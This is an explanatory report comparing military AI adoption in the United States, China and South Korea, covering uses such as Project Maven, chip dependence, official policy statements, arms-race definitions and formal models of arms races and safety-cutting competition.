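# Military AI competition among the United States, China and South Korea, and the pace of national AI adoption

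## What military AI is and why these three states are compared

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from paperwork and logistics to choosing and attacking targets. The United States and China are each trying to bring it into service faster than the other. South Korea, a US ally with a shrinking supply of conscripts and a nuclear-armed North Korea on its border, is also trying to adopt it, on a smaller scale. A program that predicts which truck will break down is very different from a drone that picks its own target, so it helps to separate the uses before comparing the countries.

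### Four uses

The most common military use of AI is probably office work and logistics, such as drafting and summarising documents, translating, scheduling repairs and ordering spare parts. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini. Mistakes in this work usually waste time or money.

In intelligence analysis, software searches images, intercepted signals and text for items that human analysts should review. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's image-recognition software marked vehicles, people and buildings in the footage, and analysts interpreted the results.

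Decision-support systems sort data and propose targets or courses of action to a human commander. Project Maven grew into one of these, the Maven Smart System, which the US software company Palantir Technologies develops. In *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity*, a Korea Times roundtable of South Korean politicians and technology experts, participants credited Maven with helping US forces identify, prioritise and strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

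The figure counts the targets US forces struck, but doesn't show how many of them Maven found or how many US forces would have struck anyway. Military staffs usually draw up the target list for the first day of a campaign long in advance. The rate also doesn't show how closely anyone checked each target. One officer approving every strike would have had at most 86 seconds per target, while fifty officers sharing the work would each have had up to 72 minutes. This difference matters for human control, the requirement that people make, or can stop, decisions to use force.

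Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. One example is the Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that Israel has sold to both China and South Korea. The launch crew chooses the area and when to launch. The Harpy then circles the area until it detects an enemy radar signal, dives into the radar and explodes. The design dates from around 1990 and follows fixed rules about radar signals, so a weapon can be autonomous without modern AI. Newer AI allows weapons to recognise targets that emit no signal, such as a parked truck in a camera image.

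Office tools, image analysis and decision support are in routine use, at least in the United States, whose practice is the best documented. Autonomous weapons are in routine use only in narrow roles, such as finding and attacking radars or, in the case of the US Navy's Phalanx gun, shooting down missiles that are about to hit a ship. There is much less public evidence for the routine use of weapons that pick out people or vehicles by themselves. Many of the drones in Ukraine are close to being autonomous weapons in the sense above but don't qualify, because a pilot chooses the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link.

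### The steps of an attack

The US military divides an attack into six steps, which it calls the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing that something is there, usually in a picture or a radio signal. Fixing means working out exactly where it is, and tracking means keeping it in view while it moves. In the targeting step, staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and get a commander's approval. Engaging means firing the weapon. Assessing means checking what the shot did, to decide whether to fire again.

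A hypothetical case illustrates where AI saves time. A truck carrying a ballistic missile leaves a tunnel, drives to a firing point, launches, and is back under cover within 30 minutes. Analysts need 12 minutes to spot it in drone or satellite images and 5 more to pin down its position. Choosing a weapon, checking for civilians and getting approval takes 15 minutes, and the missile they send takes 8 to arrive. It lands after 40 minutes, ten minutes too late. If software instead finds and locates the truck in 2 minutes, and lays out the options clearly enough that choosing, checking and approval take 6, the missile lands after 16 minutes, while the truck is still in the open.

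The missile's flight takes 8 minutes in both versions, since software does not make it fly faster, but people account for a larger share of the time before launch in the fast version. Choosing and approving took 15 of the 32 minutes before launch in the slow version and takes 6 of 8 in the fast one. Any further reduction in time has to come mostly from those 6 minutes, so the pressure on human control can grow even if no one sets out to reduce that control. If the software mistakes a fuel tanker for a missile launcher at the start, the error also reaches the commander sooner, after fewer people have looked at it. After the strike, software can compare pictures from before and after within moments, but a wrong reading can lead commanders to fire a second missile at a wreck or leave a working launcher alone.

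South Korea plans to destroy North Korean missiles before launch if an attack looks imminent. This plan, called Kill Chain, is one part of a "three-axis" system that also includes missile defence and retaliation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) attributes South Korea's 2.6 per cent rise in military spending in 2025 largely to investment in this system.

### Why armies depend on civilian companies

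Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, come from companies that sell them to the public. Governments, by contrast, ran or commissioned the work that produced the atomic bomb and the stealth aircraft. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies made 87, or 91.6 per cent, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

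Epoch AI, a research group, picks the models on the list by hand from what developers make public, so the list would miss a secret military model. But a defence ministry is unlikely to be keeping pace in secret, because of the sums involved. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States. That is about 30 per cent of US military spending in 2025 and six times South Korea's military budget.

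A state's military access to AI therefore depends on its firms, which can refuse to supply it. Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, and the Pentagon had to turn to other suppliers. Firms can also set conditions, because they keep many of their models on their own computers. Of the 95 models in Stanford HAI's count, developers released 45 through an interface that receives customers' requests and that the developer can restrict or close. An army with no willing supplier can still use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. In March 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese model GLM-5, only slightly behind the best closed model. China's government tries to pull its companies towards military work through its policy of military-civil fusion.

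Chips are the narrower bottleneck. Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia's processors make up over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. The United States has used this concentration by restricting exports of high-end processors to China. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), summarising a Pentagon report, wrote that the restrictions have constrained China's AI industry, but that smuggling networks have probably still allowed companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei to get US chips for projects "with potential military significance". This does not establish that any Chinese weapon runs on smuggled chips.

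The United States and its allies also depend on TSMC's chips. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims, although the company began production in the United States in 2025. The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, says in its annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is working to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Such a war could cut off the supply of advanced chips to the United States and its allies as well.

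States that build neither the best models nor the best chips get access to them through alliances, and may not get the best version. At the Korea Times roundtable, the South Korean legislator Lee Jun-seok compared frontier military AI with the F-22, the stealth fighter that Washington refuses to sell even to close allies while it offers them the F-16. Participants put Maven in the same class as the F-22. That comparison may be too strict, since NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir in 2025, but South Korea is not in NATO and has no promise of the same treatment.

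### The three states side by side

The United States has the strongest frontier models and the most computing power. It produced 50 notable models in 2025 and hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Its military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, Nan Tian of SIPRI expects the fall to be short-lived because Congress has approved over $1 trillion for 2026.

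China produced 30 notable models and leads the world in AI publications, citations and patents. It also has the manufacturing capacity that would matter in a war that consumed thousands of drones and missiles. The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the US rate. Chinese military spending has risen for 31 years in a row. The United States spent 3.2 times as much as China in 2024 and 2.8 times as much in 2025. The Pentagon's report describes the PLA as measuring itself against the "strong enemy", meaning the United States, and as accelerating its work on military AI.

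South Korea ranks third in Stanford's count of notable models, with five, compared with 50 for the United States and 30 for China. Four of the five came from the research laboratory of the electronics group LG. Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential cybersecurity adviser, told the Korea Times roundtable that the United States has about 50 per cent of the world's capacity to develop frontier models, China 40 per cent, and all other countries 10 per cent combined. Those shares are one expert's guess, but the Stanford count also puts South Korea far behind the two leaders.

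South Korea's strength is memory chips. An AI processor's speed is limited by how fast it receives data from the stacks of high-bandwidth memory mounted beside it. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply of this memory. Kim (2026) argues in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* that semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and digital infrastructure make South Korea a pivotal country for turning American inventions into working systems.

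The spending figures in the table below come from SIPRI. The US troop number is the strength Congress authorised for fiscal year 2026, not a headcount, and comes from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The South Korean troop number comes from The Korea Times' *8 in 10 draft dodgers violating travel rules go unpunished* (2026). Only outside estimates are available for China's troop numbers. SIPRI's figure for Chinese spending is also an estimate, well above the roughly $250 billion that Beijing announces.

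| | Military spending, 2025 | Active troops | Best model's Arena rating, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $954 billion | 1,302,800 (authorised) | 1,503 |
| China | $336 billion (estimate) | about 2 million (estimate) | 1,464 |
| South Korea | $47.8 billion | about 450,000 | no rating in the Stanford comparison |

The last column is the usual measure of the gap between US and Chinese models. On the website Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the votes are used to calculate ratings like those of chess players. According to Stanford HAI, the best US model in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent. In February 2025 the gap was 5 points, or 0.4 per cent.

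The percentages are close to meaningless because the zero of a chess-style scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing the models. The difference in points is meaningful. Under the rating formula, a model that leads by *d* points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes, which is 56 per cent for a lead of 39 points and 51 per cent for a lead of 5. So in March 2026 voters would have preferred the best US model to the best Chinese one slightly more than half the time.

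That narrow gap is in chat performance. Arena voters do not test whether a model can tell a decoy from a tank, and many military systems run on specialised image-recognition software that never appears on the site. Stanford HAI also relays doubts about the site. Developers may be able to test several variants of a model in private and keep the one that scores best, and some of a model's standing may reflect tuning to Arena's voters. Over the year to March 2026, the gap moved back and forth between near parity and the low single digits.

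### Why South Korea belongs in the comparison

South Korea's military adversary is North Korea, and it is not a third competitor in the US-China rivalry. It conscripts able-bodied men for at least 18 months to counter the North Korean threat. Its forces shrank from 563,000 in 2019 to about 450,000 in 2025, largely because there are fewer young men to conscript. This decline gives South Korea a reason to want AI regardless of how well the United States and China get along.

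South Korea is included because it shows how a competition between larger powers draws in a middle power. It is a US treaty ally and hosts US troops. UA.News' *Number of US military personnel assigned to South Korea falls to 22,332*, citing the Korea Herald, reports that 22,332 personnel were assigned there on 30 September 2026, the fewest since the Pentagon began keeping these records in 2008. Rotating units bring the total to about 28,500.

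It is harder to say how much of South Korea's build-up is a response to China. SIPRI researcher Lorenzo Scarazzato called China the "major player" in the region's spending and, in Ahram Online's *Global military spending surges on insecurity*, named South Korea, Japan and Taiwan among the states "reacting to the threat perception". But the fact sheet he co-wrote links South Korea's increase to North Korea alone. The figures fit the fact sheet better, since spending rose by 2.6 per cent in South Korea, compared with 9.7 per cent in Japan and 14 per cent in Taiwan.

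The pull is clearer in trade and technology. In 2017 the United States installed a THAAD missile-defence battery in South Korea, citing North Korean missiles. China objected that the radar could see into its territory, and it retaliated against South Korean businesses. Lim raised the dispute at the Korea Times roundtable as a warning about AI. He said US efforts to shut China out of supply chains open a market for South Korean memory chips but may also bring Chinese retaliation. Lee Jun-seok worried that North Korea could obtain an AI command system from China or Russia before South Korea has its own.

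## How Washington, Beijing and Seoul describe the competition

Washington describes military AI as a race it intends to win. Beijing denies being in a race but orders its forces to adopt AI faster. Seoul talks mainly about North Korea and running out of conscripts. All three governments write partly to persuade, so their orders to their own forces are usually better evidence of their intentions than the reasons they give foreigners.

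### The American argument for speed

The Pentagon's stated reasons for adopting AI changed between 2023 and 2026. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) justified adoption by "decision advantage", the idea that commanders who understand a situation sooner and decide better than the enemy will win a fight or deter it. The department applied this idea to supply and office work as well as to kill chains. The strategy named China as the main state to deter and noted that China and other competitors had announced plans to field AI for military advantage.

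In 2023 the Department of Defense already wanted to deploy new tools in hours or days instead of months or years, and one of its goals was to remove policy barriers. But it also drew a pyramid of what military AI needs, with good data at the bottom and "Responsible AI", its principles for the ethical design and use of the technology, at the top. The department's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023) quotes the practical reason that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, gave at the launch: "Safety is critical because unsafe systems are ineffective systems."

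Secretary of War Pete Hegseth took a different view in a memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He expects AI to redefine warfare over the next decade. He argues that commercial models are improving so quickly that forces cannot rely on models that are months or years old. In his view, the side that learns and updates fastest therefore wins, and commanders should treat how quickly their units adopt AI as a "decisive" variable. He sums this up as "speed wins" and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how far a system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth neither defines the term nor estimates the size of either risk.

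Hicks treated safety as part of what makes a weapon work, while Hegseth treats it as something to trade against speed. Hegseth's argument is most convincing for office tools. If a chatbot summarises a report badly, the reader can usually notice and the supplier can fix it, so delaying the chatbot for a year to perfect it would probably do more harm than the mistakes. Hegseth relies on this kind of correction when he asks for rapid trials in which failure speeds up improvement.

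Learning from failure works only if failures do little harm and someone notices them. Targeting software might pass every peacetime trial and mistake fuel tankers for missile launchers only when an enemy tries to fool it. Even then, the error might not be traced. Hegseth nevertheless applies one rule to every use, from the GenAI.mil chatbots to AI agents that would help with "kill chain execution". However, the board he set up to remove obstacles can waive only requirements that Congress has not written into law.

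He also does not say which country the United States is racing. The memorandum mentions only adversaries and an enemy, although its classified annex may name a country. He bases the pace on American companies, whose newest models he wants in service within 30 days of public release. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the same comparison in GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, promising that the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry". If the department measures itself against American companies, it would have reason to keep accelerating even if China stopped.

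### China's disclaimer and its orders

*China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), published by China's State Council Information Office, accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries and pursuing "absolute military superiority". It listed the THAAD battery in South Korea among the threats to China's security. It also admitted that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" and faced a widening gap in technology. It said Chinese forces had not finished mechanization (equipping troops with vehicles and modern machines) and urgently needed to improve informationization (linking forces through computer networks).

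The third stage is intelligentization, the spread of AI through every part of operations. The official English text of 2019 says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, translates the same Chinese phrase as "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA's technical term. The sentence refers to a stage that the PLA is planning for, though someone reading only the English could take it for a general remark about clever weapons.

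Six years later, in November 2025, Beijing directly addressed the idea of an AI arms race in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). China says there that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and in the same sentence that it "advances its military intelligence". In context, "military intelligence" almost certainly means intelligentization, not spying. The reasons given are worldwide military trends, China's security requirements, the practical needs of its defence and the state of its own forces.

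In its 2025 arms control paper, Beijing blames the worsening arms race on "a certain country" that seeks absolute strategic superiority. The treaties it accuses that country of leaving show that it means the United States. The Foreign Ministry similarly asked major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI in a December 2021 position paper. Military AI has moved up Beijing's agenda since its arms control papers of 1995 and 2005. The Jamestown Foundation found that the 2025 paper's chapter on "emerging fields", which covers AI, space and cyberspace, is new.

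Beijing uses more urgent language about its own forces. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030. According to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, the government intends to speed up mechanization, informationization and intelligentization together. It plans to "fast-track" unmanned and intelligent combat forces and the means to counter an enemy's, and to open better channels for bringing civilian technology into the military. The plan's opening chapters refer to seizing the initiative in "fierce international competition".

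In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (2026), K. Tristan Tang, an analyst of the Chinese military, compared the plan with its two predecessors. He found that the passages on unmanned and intelligent warfare and on an intelligentized military system are new to the five-year plans of Xi Jinping's rule, but that much of the defence chapter repeats earlier plans. He takes the repetition as a sign that past reforms disappointed the leadership. The plan is good evidence of Beijing's goals, but weaker evidence of how far the PLA will meet them by 2030.

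The disclaimer and the orders don't strictly contradict each other, because a state can modernise its army for its own reasons without trying to match anyone, as Beijing claims to be doing. But that claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, which describes the worldwide military trends as a competition that American policy has intensified. When Beijing says it follows those trends, it is partly saying that it responds to the United States.

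Beijing also defends its military spending as modest, saying that China spends less than the United States as a share of GDP, per citizen and per member of the armed forces. This is true even on SIPRI's higher estimate, which works out to roughly $170,000 for each of China's two million or so troops, against about $730,000 in the United States. The comparison somewhat understates what China's spending buys, because wages and weapons cost less there. Low spending also doesn't rule out an arms race, which depends on how fast a state is building up and why.

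### South Korea's shortage of soldiers

In his budget speech to parliament on 2 November 2026, President Lee Jae Myung promised to quickly turn South Korea's armed forces into a "smart, elite force" that combines crewed and uncrewed systems "based on AI, robots and drones", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. The article also mentions North Korea's recent tests of a precision-guided torpedo system and an intermediate-range hypersonic missile. Pyongyang said both used AI, which outsiders cannot easily check.

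Falling troop numbers are the stronger argument, because they do not depend on what North Korea says about its weapons. South Korea's forces shrank by a fifth between 2019 and 2025, and the next generation of conscripts has already been born. Statistics Korea counted about 230,000 births in 2023, roughly 118,000 of them boys. If each year's cohort were that size and every man in it served for 18 months at age 20, conscripts would fill about 177,000 places at any one time in the early 2040s, well under half of the military's present strength. Professional soldiers or machines would have to make up the difference, unless the government extended service or began conscripting women.

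This is a good reason to put cameras and software in guard posts, or to have one operator control several drones, but less clearly a reason to develop a frontier model. Lee has promised since his 2025 election campaign to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and in the November speech he called the country's own model a "national strategic asset", giving mostly economic reasons. There is also a military reason, since an army with a capable domestic model does not need a foreign supplier's permission to use it. South Korea already ranks third in Stanford's count of notable models, far behind China, so third place alone would not bring that independence.

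Some South Korean officials expect AI to become a strategic deterrent comparable to nuclear weapons. *AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul* (Yoo, 2026) connects this view with the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where AI has shortened the time that armies need to find and attack targets. The comparison seems overdrawn, because a nuclear test shows a rival what a weapon does, while software is hard to demonstrate. Ved Shinde's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, published by the Lowy Institute, recounts a similar argument by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, that an opponent might take the announcement of autonomous weapons for a bluff. South Korean officials also have a motive to hope the comparison is true, since their country has no nuclear weapons and faces a neighbour that does.

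### Whether the build-up is an arms race

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up forces unusually fast in response to one another. Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" in passing, in a paragraph about designing software so that engineers can swap parts. Several researchers had objected to the phrase years earlier.

Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, argued in *The frame problem* (2019) that AI is not a weapon and that the phrase "arms race" misdescribes a competition that involves whole economies. A government can count a rival's warheads and build more, but it cannot do the same with translation software, maintenance schedules and image recognition, which serve different purposes and often come from civilian firms.

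Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, made a more testable case in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's criteria, which define an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic pressures. Growth of 4 or 5 per cent a year is normal on this test, and growth above about 10 per cent is abnormal. Scharre found no arms race in AI, which then accounted for less than 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He still worried that the competition would push states to field unsafe systems, a danger that formal models of racing also examine.

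The 2025 spending figures mostly support him. The table shows inflation-adjusted changes reported by SIPRI, except the combined figure for the three states, which is calculated from SIPRI's data.

| | Change in military spending, 2024 to 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| United States | −7.5% |
| China (estimate) | +7.4% |
| South Korea | +2.6% |
| The three together | about −4% |
| Asia and Oceania | +8.1% |
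| Europe | +14% |
| World without the United States | +9.2% |

None of the three countries increased its spending by more than 10 per cent, and their combined spending fell. Spending in Europe did grow on the scale Wallace had in mind, mainly because of Russia's war in Ukraine.

US military spending fell in 2025 partly because the United States stopped approving new aid for Ukraine. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, Washington had approved $127 billion in such aid over the previous three years, or about $42 billion a year. Even with $42 billion taken out of the 2024 total, spending fell by about 3 per cent in 2025.

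The picture for 2026 is less clear. Congress has approved more than $1 trillion, and spending above about $1.05 trillion would be growth of over 10 per cent before inflation. Much of that would be a rebound, since a total just over $1 trillion would only return spending to roughly its 2024 level, which was about $1.03 trillion in 2025 prices. In January 2026 President Trump called for $1.5 trillion in 2027, an increase of almost half. If Congress funded that in full, the United States would be far past Wallace's threshold. China's 7.4 per cent, above his normal range but below his abnormal one, would still not meet the other half of the test.

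Total military spending is also a poor measure of AI competition. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, a little over 1 per cent of its budget. That amount could double without changing the total, and SIPRI's figures would not show it. In 1958 Samuel Huntington, another political scientist, distinguished between quantitative arms races, in which rivals accumulate more of the same weapons, and qualitative ones, in which they keep replacing weapons with better ones. A qualitative race can take place without an increase in total spending. If military AI competition is an arms race at all, it is probably qualitative, and Scharre's spending test would tend to miss it.

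The evidence on motive is mixed. China's papers refer repeatedly to American conduct, and the Pentagon's 2023 strategy referred to Chinese plans, which fits the definition. Hegseth's memorandum mostly cites the pace of American industry. South Korea's main rival is North Korea, and domestic pressures, chiefly its birth rate, would push it towards AI even without a rival. The build-up of 2025 and 2026 weakens Scharre's conclusion somewhat for the United States and China, mainly because each now cites the other or a race as a reason to hurry. So far, it has little bearing on his point about total spending.

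### Whether the word itself does harm

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at the University of Cambridge, argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists. It makes the other side an enemy, which discourages cooperation on safety, and it favours quick decisions over careful ones. It can also start a race, because a government that believes it is behind will hurry, and its rival will see this and hurry too.

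The American "missile gap" is the best-known precedent. In the late 1950s, US politicians and some intelligence officials claimed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, many more than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim in 1960. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s.

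More recently, Hegseth wrote in his memorandum that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins". His conclusion about imperfect alignment follows almost immediately and relies on that premise. This is close to what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted, although it doesn't prove that the word "race" caused the policy. Hegseth also wants fewer reviews because he regards them as leftovers of an older bureaucracy, so he might have cut them anyway.

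Defenders of the American position reply that a government facing a real rival has to compete, whatever words it uses. If the PLA used AI to find US ships in minutes, avoiding the word "race" would not make the ships any safer. China's conduct supports this argument, since Beijing rejects the word in its papers for foreign readers but still orders its forces to speed up. The PLA publishes little about what its systems can do, so American planners have to guess. Tang advises them to assume a capable adversary, and Beijing says it also prepares for the worst case.

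The reply shows that Washington has to compete, but not that it has to compete on Hegseth's terms. An army that fields a targeting system six months early gains nothing if the system fails in its first battle. In 2023 the Pentagon had the same rival in mind and also wanted AI quickly, but planned to reserve wide adoption for tools that had passed rigorous testing. Hegseth could answer that commercial models now improve faster than the 2023 procedures could test them. That is true of many procedures, but it is as much a reason to test faster as to accept more risk.

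## How rivalry could drive up spending and cut safety testing

Rivalry can reinforce itself in two ways. A state may buy more weapons because its rival has bought more, and it may test them less because testing takes time. Researchers have used equations to model both loops and identify the conditions each requires, but the equations cannot prove that the United States and China are in either one.

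### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a big fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany started building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, but that no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany aimed its navy at Britain, but he thinks the British often forgot that German colonies and trade were already at their mercy.

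Rivalry could grow even if no country wants a war. South Korea wants software that finds missile trucks in satellite images so that it can stop a North Korean launch, but the same software could find Chinese trucks. China objected to the THAAD missile-defense radar in South Korea for a similar reason.

The security dilemma is worst for states that would be in serious danger if they misjudged a rival. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, but Austria could not because it had strong neighbours on every side. The United States is closer to Britain's position, while South Korea, whose capital is about 50 kilometres from the North Korean border, is closer to Austria's.

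### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began working on a mathematical account of arms races while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the equations and the research that followed. For two countries, A and B, they are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is A's level of arms, for example its yearly military spending, and y is B's. The left-hand sides are how fast those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly A and B react to each other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", which is how much a country's existing arms slow its buying of more. He called g and h "grievance", a constant push to arm that would be present even if the rival had no arms.

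Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which gives x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl). Whether spending settles at these levels depends on how strongly each country reacts to the other. Suppose A adds one unit of arms. If A then held still, B would settle l/b units higher. A would react to each of those units by adding k/a units, or kl/ab in total. Spending settles if ab > kl, because each round of reaction is then smaller than the one before. If kl is larger than ab, each round is bigger and spending keeps climbing.

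The textbook method gives the same answer. A disturbance dies out if both of the system's eigenvalues, the rates at which disturbances grow, are negative. Their sum, −(a + b), is always negative, and their product is ab − kl, so both are negative exactly when ab > kl.

Suppose a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 1, time is measured in years, and both countries start with zero spending. If k = l = 0.3, then ab is 0.25 and kl is 0.09, and each country's spending settles at 0.8 / 0.16 = 5. If k = l = 0.6, then kl is 0.36, which is greater than ab, so spending grows without limit.

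| Years elapsed | Each side's arms, k = l = 0.3 | Each side's arms, k = l = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 190.9 |

The model's only limit on spending is fatigue, and it leaves out the decision to go to war. Richardson said it described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". It also covers only two countries, and Smith points out that three can be unstable together even if every pair is stable. With the numbers above, three mutual rivals with a reaction strength of 0.3 each respond to two others, which has the same effect as a strength of 0.6 between two countries, so spending grows without limit.

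For AI, the most important omission in the equations is uncertainty about what the other country has. American planners have to guess what the PLA's software can do, and cautious planners guess high. If both sides overestimate the other's arms by half, a reaction strength of 0.3 has the same effect as one of 0.45. Both then settle at 20 instead of 5, so hidden capabilities could make a rivalry four times as expensive without making it a runaway race.

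### Cutting safety to finish first

Rivalry could also lead to less safety testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when µ is high,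 because the gaps in capability between teams are then usually too wide to close by cutting safety.

Each team lowers its safety until the added chance of winning no longer outweighs the added risk of disaster if it wins. The table shows the resulting risk for two teams and µ = 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, e = 1 | Risk of disaster, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
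| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, but knowledge, surprisingly, raises it. If e = 1 and the leader can see that it is 0.4 ahead, it sets its safety at 0.4, because the follower could then draw level only by dropping every precaution. The leader wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If it were ahead by 1 or more, it could take every precaution without being overtaken. A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether a rival is close, so it weighs an average case, in which skimping on safety gains too little to be worth the danger. This result depends on there being few teams. With five instead of two, and e = 1, the risk in the top row rises from 0 to 60 per cent.

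The top row hardly applies to governments, which know something about their own programmes. The useful comparison is between 33 and 42 per cent, and even its direction can change. Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer if everyone's capability is public. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states and a dangerous military technology, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close compete harder. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states, a lagging state holds back a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. The dangerous combination in that model is a bitter rivalry with a capable state in second place.

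The model fits military AI only partly. Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment is close to the reasoning of a team in the model, but the model assumes a finish line and a disaster that hurts everyone equally. Armies replace their software repeatedly, and a faulty targeting program mostly harms the army that uses it and nearby civilians, so that army has its own reason to test, regardless of what its rival does. The model fits better where a failure would hurt both sides, as when a false warning sets off a war.

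### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether two rivals can escape such a loop depends on what each wants most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while the other holds back, which here means testing properly before use. In a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit, each side most wants both to hold back. This report scores the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) in the order Jervis gives.

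| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state scores one point more by racing whatever the other side does, so in a single round both race and score 2 each, when both could have scored 3 by holding back. In the stag hunt, the best choice depends on how much a state trusts the other to hold back. If it puts that probability at p, its expected score is 4p + (1 − p) for holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better when p is above one half.

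Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used this kind of comparison to work out when AI companies have reason to develop their systems responsibly. Companies have more reason to do so if they trust each other more, gain more from joint restraint, lose less by being the only careful one, gain less by being the only careless one, or would all suffer more from a race. Suppose holding back alone scores 1.5 instead of 1. In the stag hunt, the trust a state needs falls from one half to one third. In the prisoner's dilemma nothing changes, since racing still scores higher whatever the other state does. This is why Askell and colleagues consider the stag hunt easier to solve. Anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not the reverse.

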